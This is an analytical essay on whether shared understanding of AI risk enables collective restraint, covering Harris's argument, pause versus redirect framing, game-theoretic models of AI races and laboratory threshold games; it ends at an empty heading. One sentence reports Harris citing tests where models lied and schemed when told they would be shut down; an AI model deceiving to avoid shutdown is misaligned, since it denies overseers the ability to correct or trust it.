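# Clarity about AI risk, collective action and the framing of policy choices

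## The claim that clarity produces agency

Defenders of the claim that "clarity produces agency" hold that a society can change the course of a dangerous technology once its members understand where that course leads and know that the others understand it too. The best-known version comes from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigned about social media before turning to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. A companion claim is that whether people hear a remedy described as a pause, a ban, a slow-down or a change of direction affects which policies they consider at all. Political scientists developed this idea long before anyone applied it to AI.

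Clarity here means an accurate and widely shared understanding of a technology's danger and where the present course leads. Collective agency means the ability of a group, up to a whole society, to choose a course together and carry it out. The link between them is causal, since a population could understand a danger perfectly and have no means of acting on it, and a government could act decisively on a misunderstanding. The Center for Humane Technology also presents the link as causal in *What We Do*, a description of its work, where it writes that clarifying society's problems with technology "empowers the public to act".

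### Harris's argument, step by step

Harris set out the argument most fully in a TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) distinguishes the "possible" of a technology, what it could do at its best, from the "probable", what its builders' incentives make likely. For AI he sees two probable outcomes, both bad. If governments deregulate and companies release powerful models to everyone ("Let It Rip"), he expects chaos through fraud, deepfakes, hacking and biological misuse. If a few trusted firms or states keep the models to themselves ("Lock It Down"), he expects an unprecedented concentration of power. Both scenarios assume that AI obeys whoever holds it. Harris doubts this, citing tests in which models lied and schemed when told that they would be shut down. Meanwhile, companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches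 people across most intellectual work, and the race rewards shortcuts on safety. Harris calls this course insane and asks why it continues if nobody wants it.

1. People are confused about where AI leads. Some expect it to cure cancer and others expect ruin, so no common judgment forms.
2. Amid the confusion, each developer reasons that if it holds back, someone else will build the technology anyway. Holding back then looks pointless.
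3. The course comes to seem inevitable, and that belief fulfils itself, because few people try to prevent what they think nobody can prevent.
4. Suppose instead that everyone found the course unacceptable and knew that everyone else did. The rational choice would then be to coordinate on finding another path, even before anyone knew what it was.

Harris sums this up as "Clarity generates agency". His argument relies heavily on a distinction between "inevitable" and "difficult". He argues that believing an outcome is inevitable stifles both imagination and action, whereas believing that avoiding it is difficult leaves room to try. To support the distinction, he asks whether the laws of physics would still push AI into society if no one on Earth wanted it to arrive in this way, and answers that they obviously would not.

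The thought experiment does not prove enough to support the argument. It shows that building the technology is not physically necessary, but hardly anyone claims that it is. A race can continue even if every participant dislikes it, as long as each dislikes losing more. Clarity would at most make everyone dislike the course we are on, which is far from making nobody want to build the technology. Only the fourth step of the argument can close that gap.

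The second and third steps are better supported, at least as a description of how developers have talked. Harris called the pattern a competitive logic that reinforces itself (Fortune, 2026), and he used it to explain the history of the leading AI companies in a March 2026 interview with the podcast The Great Simplification. In his account, Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI because he did not trust Google to build such a system alone, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic because he did not trust OpenAI to build it safely. The American companies then invoked China, which Harris said had shown little interest in AGI until the American race helped to create that interest. Harris is a campaigner, and the companies would tell this history differently. But his account shows how the belief that "someone else will build it" can be self-fulfilling, since a developer who acts on it when it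 is false may cause it to become true a few years later.

Harris cites three precedents as evidence that the cycle can break: the nuclear test ban treaty, restraint on editing the human germ line, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He also points to one failure, social media, where he thinks people didn't see the incentives clearly in time. He grants that AI is much harder than any of the three precedents.

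### What "everyone knows that everyone knows" adds

The fourth step requires common knowledge, which is stronger than wide agreement. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Logicians write *Ep* for "everyone in the group knows *p*". Widespread knowledge requires only *Ep*, while common knowledge requires the whole series *Ep*, *EEp*, *EEEp* and so on. Harris's phrase describes the second level, *EEp*.

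The higher levels, which are beliefs about what others believe, can change what a sensible person does. A developer that privately thinks the race reckless will still race if it believes that its rivals are untroubled and expects them to race. Learning that the rivals are worried too may not change its decision. If it suspects that they still think it is untroubled, it will expect them to race out of fear of it, and it has the same reason to keep going. Privately convincing developers of the danger, however many are convinced, does not remove this problem. A public event that people knowingly watch together can supply every level at once.

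Harris thinks film can create this common knowledge. His model is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television drama about nuclear war. Soviet television later broadcast it too, and viewers in each country then knew that viewers in the other had seen it. He hopes *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, will have a similar effect. Harris credits the older film with contributing to the Reykjavik summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because of a note that the film's director recalled receiving from the White House. But Harris dates the Soviet broadcast to 1989, and the summit took place in October 1986, so common knowledge between the two publics can't explain it. The film may still have influenced Reagan through its American viewers.

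Knowing that others find the course unacceptable leads a party to expect them to stop only if each party would hold back when it expected the others to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which cheating is each party's best choice whatever the others do, each party would still race, even if it were common knowledge that everyone regrets the result. Harris himself described the AI race in the language of the prisoner's dilemma in the March interview. If he meant the term strictly, his fourth step fails, and the payoffs have to change as well as the beliefs.

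Harris seems to half accept this. In November 2025, on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, he said the main reason for inaction was a lack of "collective clarity". In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the spring 2026 episode that introduced the Center's AI Roadmap of policy proposals, he still spoke of creating clarity that would create agency. But the Center's introduction conceded that understanding the problem is not enough, and Harris added that society will ultimately need laws, because only laws can bind companies that each fear losing to a less careful rival.

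In an interview with The Great Simplification, Harris said he keeps on his desk *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's book about how people avoid knowledge of atrocities. He recalled those who smuggled out photographs of concentration camps, thinking that the evidence would be enough. He also conceded that a person who sees no way out has no incentive to accept a devastating truth, since accepting it would only bring depression or denial. Campaigners therefore have to describe the other path. This is hard to reconcile with the TED talk, in which people could agree to coordinate before they knew what the path was, and Harris moved back towards that position later in the interview. If the concession is right, though, the way the remedy is described affects whether people take in the danger at all, as well as which policy a society picks.

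### Frames and the list of options

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain features of a situation and making them stand out, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgment or "treatment recommendation", and often several of these at once. His example is the Cold War frame in American news. Stories that used it presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Scholars have never settled on one definition of framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory*. Entman's is useful here because it treats the recommended remedy as a separate part of the frame.

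A risk frame tells people what the danger is (extinction, job loss, harm to children), while a remedy frame tells them what kind of response is in question. Speakers usually combine the two. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This statement contained almost nothing beyond a risk frame and did not ask for a pause. Yet *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, calls both "the Pause letters" and reports that this is their colloquial name, so the second statement is known by a remedy that only the first proposed.

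Clarity about a technology's power, without clarity about what to do, could also feed the race to build it, which is worse for Harris's claim. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes how a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may shrink to "superintelligence is coming" as it spreads. (Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) The shorter message excites investors and entrepreneurs, so a warning meant to slow the technology speeds it up. The study proposes this as a plausible mechanism but does not measure its effect.

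Entman gives two examples of how much a frame can do, and they show different things. One is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters kept both options the same but described the certain one as leaving 400 people to die, 22 percent chose it.

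The other example is the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. News coverage offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians and journalists argued hard over which was better and barely considered negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The frame altered the option set, the list of policies that people are asked to choose among or think to consider. Entman describes a loop that kept the list short. Journalists did not treat views outside it as newsworthy, unpublicised views gained few adherents, and leaders who felt no public pressure had no reason to add options. He also notes that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, who bring beliefs of their own.

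The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had made a broader version of the point a generation earlier, in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) argues that the sides in politics, unlike those in a college debate, do not agree beforehand on the question. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", because whoever chooses the alternatives chooses the conflict, and each conflict divides people differently. *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People* (Schattschneider, 1960), illustrates this by drawing a circle for the whole electorate and dividing it with different lines. Each new line creates new allies, enemies and majorities, though nobody has changed their mind.

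Schattschneider's sentence was about the broad question of what a society fights about and who ends up on which side, though people often quote it as if it were about lists of policy options. Both meanings apply to AI.

### Pause and redirect

The most common example in the AI debate is the contrast between pausing AI development and redirecting it. Pausing means temporarily halting the development of systems above some level of capability. Redirecting means changing which systems people build, and under what rules and incentives, without necessarily halting development.

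The pause frame places policies on a single scale, from no restraint to a full stop. *The Economist* used that scale in the spring of 2023 when it wrote that "heavy regulation, or indeed a pause, today seems an over-reaction", a passage the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu quoted to a White House advisory council in *Rethinking AI* (2023). A reader of that sentence can only want more restraint or less. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power in society, finds the same scale across mainstream accounts of AI policy, which mostly treat safety and innovation as a zero-sum trade.

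Acemoglu asks instead what kind of AI to build. Tony Ditta reports that he argued for changing the direction of technology at a Harvard event titled "The Imperative to Redirect Technological Change". His 2026 newspaper article *World must carefully consider AI's purpose* lists antitrust action against dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements human workers, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over their data. A government could adopt all of these at any speed of AI development, so a scale from "go" to "stop" barely captures them.

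Acemoglu and Harris both reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Acemoglu complains that most commentators who worry about automation and surveillance assume that both are inherent in AI. He is more cautious than Harris about what clarity can achieve. In his 2026 article, he welcomed Pope Leo's appeal for moral clarity about AI and said that it made a response "a little more likely". That is a much weaker claim than "clarity generates agency", and easier to believe. He then called for the debate to move from exhortation to concrete choices.

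Proposals to redirect AI also leave things out. A respondent to Acemoglu in Boston Review objected that his account of politics omitted social justice, and cited an online passport system in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. According to *Measuring the Machine*, virtually all critics of the 2023 letters similarly thought that the letters neglected the harms AI was already doing.

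Schattschneider's circle helps to explain why campaigners care which word is used. A trade union member might use a chatbot every day and fear that her employer will replace her with one. In a vote on a pause, she would be deciding whether she wants the technology held back, and she may well vote no. A vote on whether employers should have to build AI around their workers would set her against the companies she had sided with on the pause.

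Harris frames his remedy as steering. He told The Great Simplification that he was "pro steering" and was not advocating an end to AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *What We Do* makes the point more flatly: "We don't need to slow innovation — we need to raise its standards". His position is not entirely consistent, since in the same interview he wanted AI developed more slowly and carefully and called for international agreements on systems that humanity could not control. In the TED talk, after describing the present course as insane, he offered steps he called simple and uncontroversial, such as restricting manipulative AI companions for children, setting standards for product liability and protecting whistleblowers. He did not include a halt among them. The labels "Let It Rip" and "Lock It Down" also define the alternatives, and a halt has no obvious place between them.

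The same campaigners can also use different frames at different times. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, says that no single group can "redirect the course of AI development". One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause.

### Four testable claims

The arguments about clarity and about remedies together contain four logically independent claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

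The claim that understanding is necessary for action would be false if a society restrained a dangerous technology while hardly anyone understood the danger, perhaps because the technology was expensive, a rival product was ready, or officials had other motives. The claim's truth also depends on who has to understand. If it was enough in some past case for a few dozen scientists and diplomats to understand, the claim could still hold for decision-makers but would fail for the public, the audience Harris addresses.

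In its pure form, the claim is that understanding is sufficient for action. It would be contradicted by a population that understood a danger accurately and widely, over a long period, and carried on as before. Harris's remarks about laws and denial suggest that he no longer holds this version, though the slogan still expresses it. If an observer counts people as clear only once they act, no failure can count against the claim. Harris comes close to this with social media, where he says that evidence of harm accumulated, people went on doubting, and the lack of clarity explains the failure. A fair test has to measure what people understood separately from what they did. A weaker version, that understanding only makes action more likely, is not refuted by individual failures and has to be tested by comparing many cases.

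*The understanding must be common knowledge, not merely widespread.* If groups in which each member privately knows of a danger coordinate just as well as groups in which a public announcement tells everyone at once, then coordination does not require people to know what others know. The same would follow if people behaved no differently after learning that their worries were widely shared. Making beliefs public can also reveal that others do not intend to hold back, and common knowledge of that would strengthen the case for racing.

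*The remedy frame changes which policies people consider.* This claim would be false if people and legislators arrived at the same list of policies, with the same level of support for each, whether the discussion began from a pause or from a redirection. It is hard to test because a pause and a redirection are different policies, unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, so a gap in support between them may reflect a sensible preference rather than a framing effect. The experimenter has to keep the policy fixed and change its label, or keep the policies fixed and change the other options listed with them. Even then, a survey that gives people a list cannot show how the list came about, which is what interested Schattschneider. Entman also warns that the public's true opinion is hard to separate from the frames. If three wordings of a question yield 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, choosing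 the "real" figure would require agreement on which wording was fairest, and the contending parties are unlikely to agree.

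## What game theory says about shared knowledge and restraint

Harris's fourth step, from common knowledge of a danger to coordination, works only if each party would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have one standard model for situations that meet this condition and another for situations that do not.

In the prisoner's dilemma, shared knowledge does not lead to restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, although both would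 do better if both stayed silent. Mutual betrayal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. More information would not help the suspects, because they already know what each choice leads to.

Two parties are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, if each would hold back when sure that the other would too. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects his partner to turn up goes after the stag, and one who doubts it settles for a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase rabbits, and both hunters prefer the first. Neither wants to cheat a partner he trusts, so cooperation fails only if they doubt each other.

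### Two developers and a known risk

A small example shows how a change in the perceived danger can turn one game into the other. Two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back. They agree that the chance of catastrophe is *p* if one or both race, and zero if neither does. In a catastrophe, each loses 10. If no catastrophe occurs, each gets 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced; if only one raced, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

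Averaging over the two possible outcomes gives the payoffs. Racing alone, for example, is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*.

| What happens | Payoff to the developer | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − 14*p* | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| It holds back, the other races | −10*p* | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 − 11*p* | 0.45 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

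If the rival races, racing too beats holding back by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The rival has already exposed both developers to the danger, so holding back does not make either of them safer. (Restraint would look better if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.) If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4 − 14*p*. Racing is then better when *p* is below 1/14, about 7 percent, and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that threshold, restraint is better and they are in an assurance game.

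The probability of catastrophe at which the game changes depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. Relative to mutual restraint, a developer gains 1 by winning alone and loses 13 in a catastrophe, so the game changes at one chance in fourteen. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives the same kind of threshold. It is 10 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would follow if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good. People who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about which game they are in. One reader of the essay added that a leader who hopes superintelligence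 will save him from ageing may value victory far more than his citizens do.

Above the crossing point, a developer still has to judge what the other will do. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the other holds back. If the other does, restraint beats racing by 14*p* − 1. If the other races, restraint loses by 1 − *p*. Restraint is the better bet when

*q*(14*p* − 1) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *q* > (1 − *p*)/(13*p*).

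When *p* is 10 percent, each developer must think it at least 69 percent likely that the other will hold back. When *p* is 20 percent, 31 percent is enough. Just above the 7 percent crossing point, each must be nearly certain. Agreeing on the risk changes the game, but the developers still need to trust each other. If both know that *p* is 20 percent but expect the other to race, they will race and get −1.2 each instead of 3. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. With these payoffs, that would place them in an assurance game, though according to Harris each helped to found an AI company because he distrusted a rival.

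Fear of losing raises the trust each side needs in its rival before holding back. Suppose the payoff from being left behind is −3 if there is no catastrophe, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser. The crossing point stays at 7 percent because it is calculated assuming the rival holds back. But the trust needed rises from 69 to 90 percent when *p* is 10 percent, and from 31 to 64 percent when *p* is 20 percent. The essay is right that worry about losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but that worry can still make the good equilibrium very hard to reach.

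Understanding the technology better may also raise the value of winning. The essay's author quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He argued that two governments alert enough to take the danger seriously would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. In the example, if the prize for winning alone rises from 4 to 8, the crossing point moves from 7 to 28 percent. Developers who learned both that the danger was 20 percent and that the prize was twice what they had thought would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Clarity about AI can therefore encourage either restraint or racing, depending on whether beliefs about the danger or the prize change more.

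### Why the knowledge has to be common

The calculation so far has assumed that both developers agree on *p* and know that they agree. Suppose instead that each privately puts *p* at 10 percent and neither knows what the other thinks. A developer that puts *p* at only 5 percent will race whatever it expects the other to do, because it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. So if either developer thinks there is more than a 31 percent chance that the other puts *p* at 5 percent, it will race too.

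If the first developer learns that the second is just as worried, the same 31 percent limit applies to the second's doubts about the first, and then to doubts at each further level of belief. A joint public statement can resolve the doubts at every level at once.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first formal account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and it explains how people with finite minds can manage an infinite series of beliefs. A public event gives everyone reason to believe a fact and to believe that the others have the same reason, so no one has to work through the levels of belief one by one. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used the idea to explain seemingly unrelated practices, including political ceremonies, Super Bowl advertising and the circular layout of festivals in the French Revolution. In a circle, people can see both the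 event and one another watching it.

Chwe starts from people who want to take part only if others do, as in an assurance game. His explanation does not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. It also gives only qualified support to Harris's hopes for film. A film that everyone knows everyone has seen could establish that the public is worried. But rivals in an assurance game also need to know what the other side will do, and even perfect common knowledge that *p* is 20 percent leaves both equilibria in place.

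Promises do not solve the problem either, because a developer that intends to race still gains if its rival holds back (when *p* is 20 percent, it gets 1.2 instead of −1.2) and so has a motive to promise restraint falsely. If only one developer understands the danger, both will race. The unworried developer races whatever it expects its rival to do, and the worried one races because it anticipates this.

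In the example, the requirement is less severe because the developers can tolerate some doubt. They can tolerate more as the danger grows, up to 69 percent when *p* is 20 percent. The requirement is also less severe for real people, who do not reason through endless levels of belief. Laboratory experiments have to test how people behave when they know or do not know where the danger lies.

### The race between states as a trust dilemma

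Late in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer the case for such a race by accepting its premises. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous:

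- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.
- A system able to overpower the strongest armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
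- Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would hold enough power to overturn the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

They conclude that states that see all this would prefer that nobody raced. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is read first.) The trust threshold in this game is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. This supports their claim that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work.

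Another example in the same paper points the other way. The United States is about to complete a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state bent on survival would go ahead. The United States would stop only if it thought the chance of China building the system was below 10 percent, which means being more than 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint. Most of the practical disagreement about treaties lies between 11 and 90 percent, and calling the real race a "trust dilemma" does not establish where in that range it falls.

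Katzke and Futerman's argument also relies heavily on the assumption that states act to protect themselves and not to dominate others. A government that valued supremacy for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. For states that do fit the assumption, they expect political will to be a bigger obstacle than technical verification. They focus mainly on shared understanding among political leaders and say little about the public.

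Abraham and colleagues reach a similar division with fewer assumptions about military power. In their model, coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and both countries bear a cost *c* if either accelerates. Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, and a coordination game otherwise. For instance, if accelerating raises the chance of coming first to 75 percent, and first place is worth 8 more than second, the countries can settle on restraint once the shared cost exceeds 2. They stress that restraint requires both common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what each side is doing. In another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding shared existential risks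 to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In the 2025 RAND model, countries may also hold back without agreeing that the risk is large. If they choose repeatedly, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. That threat can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each side can detect cheating and benefits more from steady development in the meantime than from mutual racing. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the countries have less future benefit to lose. Restraint would then depend more on an agreed view of the danger.

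Being ahead or behind can matter as much as the size of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, models two states that each race or pause, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that both race if catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a game of trust, and above that each pauses whatever the other does.

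Unequal states can act differently even when they agree about the danger. A leader that would win 88 percent of contests if both states made the same choice will pause, even against a racing rival, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", because the laggard uses the leader's caution to catch up. The laggard is more cautious in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy risky technology. If it is weak, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

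When two states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, they continue the contest at maximum safety, and one of them still wins. This is closer to a slow-down than to a halt, so the model supports an agreed slower pace better than it supports the prohibition that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

The best-known opposing result comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI can be in more danger when they know more about one another.

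Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

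Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know. When no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), or full safety if that ratio is 1 or more. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If the lead is small, the leader has to cut safety until trying to overtake is no longer worth the risk for the runner-up.

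For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of skill | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In the first two rows, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private. When capabilities are private, the winner takes a big risk only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes a big risk whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. But in the last row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low, public capabilities are safer than private ones. Extra teams usually add danger. With five teams, high enmity and µ = 2, the risk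 under complete ignorance rises from zero to 60 percent.

The unknown in this model is which teams are strong. Every team already knows that cutting safety raises the chance of disaster, and by exactly how much, so the result gives no reason to keep people ignorant of the danger. It is also of limited use for reasoning about extinction, because at the highest level of enmity a team in the model has no reason to prefer a rival's safe success to extinction. The model assumes that some team always builds the AI, so it leaves out the outcome in which nobody races, which both sides prefer in the assurance game.

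### Knowing the danger and knowing who is ahead

Later work overturned part of the result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and vary how reliably a small lead brings victory, which they call decisiveness. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and take fewer risks, or that they are close and take more. The first effect is larger in all but highly decisive races, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability. In their numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer when the decisiveness parameter reaches 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where capabilities run up to 1.44, wins about 65 percent of the time. It is still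 always at least as safe for teams to know no capabilities, including their own, as to know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. Yet by their own figures the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. Ignorance may have started the race, but most of the build-up came after the United States learned the truth, so something else must have kept it going.

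In the same paper, the race also becomes safer, or at least no less safe, the worse states on average consider a disaster to be. This holds whether capabilities are unknown, private or public, and it is the closest these models come to supporting Harris. But the result concerns how much states mind a disaster, so a campaign would have to change the attitudes of the governments that run the race as well as those of the public.

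Warnings about AI often also say that superintelligence is possible and near, which can encourage racing rather than restraint. A campaigner who says "this will kill us, and it is two years away" gives listeners a reason to hurry as well as a reason to hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the early atomic bomb programme. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the Manhattan Project went on to cost 0.4 percent of American GDP. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that confidence in the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing.

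Sharing knowledge of the danger while keeping capabilities secret can be hard in an assurance game, because each side also needs to know whether the other is holding back, and inspectors who check that may learn how far the other side has got. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence could avoid this problem, since the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep those apart from computers running military AI. They acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much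 less computing power. *The IAEA Solution* offers a different bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with the laggard if the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

In practice, neither side may know who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that such uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance of capabilities is safest. Rendall and colleagues worry more about war, because two states that cannot measure the balance of power may each conclude that they would win, and fight. Uncertainty about who is ahead could therefore reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety while making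 armed conflict more likely.

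## Laboratory games with a known or unknown danger point

Game theory assumes that players calculate, but real people may trust more readily than the models predict or refuse to pay for anyone else's safety. Researchers have therefore tested similar problems on volunteers playing for money. Most of the games below come from climate change research and none is about AI, but they come close to testing Harris's fourth step directly because the experimenter controls what each player knows about the danger and the other players.

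### Paying to avert a probable loss

Manfred Milinski, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, and colleagues devised the basic game in 2008. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to build a joint fund of €120. In each round a player could pay in €0, €2 or €4. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the condition.

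Most groups missed the target. Even at 90 percent, only about half reached it.

Some of these failures made financial sense. If every player pays an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays and the danger is 10 percent, each player keeps €40 nine times out of ten, or €36 on average. At 50 percent, the average is €20, the same as from paying. The group clearly gains by paying only at 90 percent, where paying nothing leaves each player with €4 on average. At that level, a player who expects the others to pay their shares should pay too, which makes it an assurance game. About half the groups still ended up in the bad equilibrium, although the players knew how much they could lose, how likely the loss was and what it would cost to prevent.

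The players in that game could not tell each other what they intended. In a later version, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues let players propose a group target and pledge their own contributions. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that all groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold. The two versions differ in other ways, so communication may not account for the whole improvement.

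### A known threshold and an unknown one

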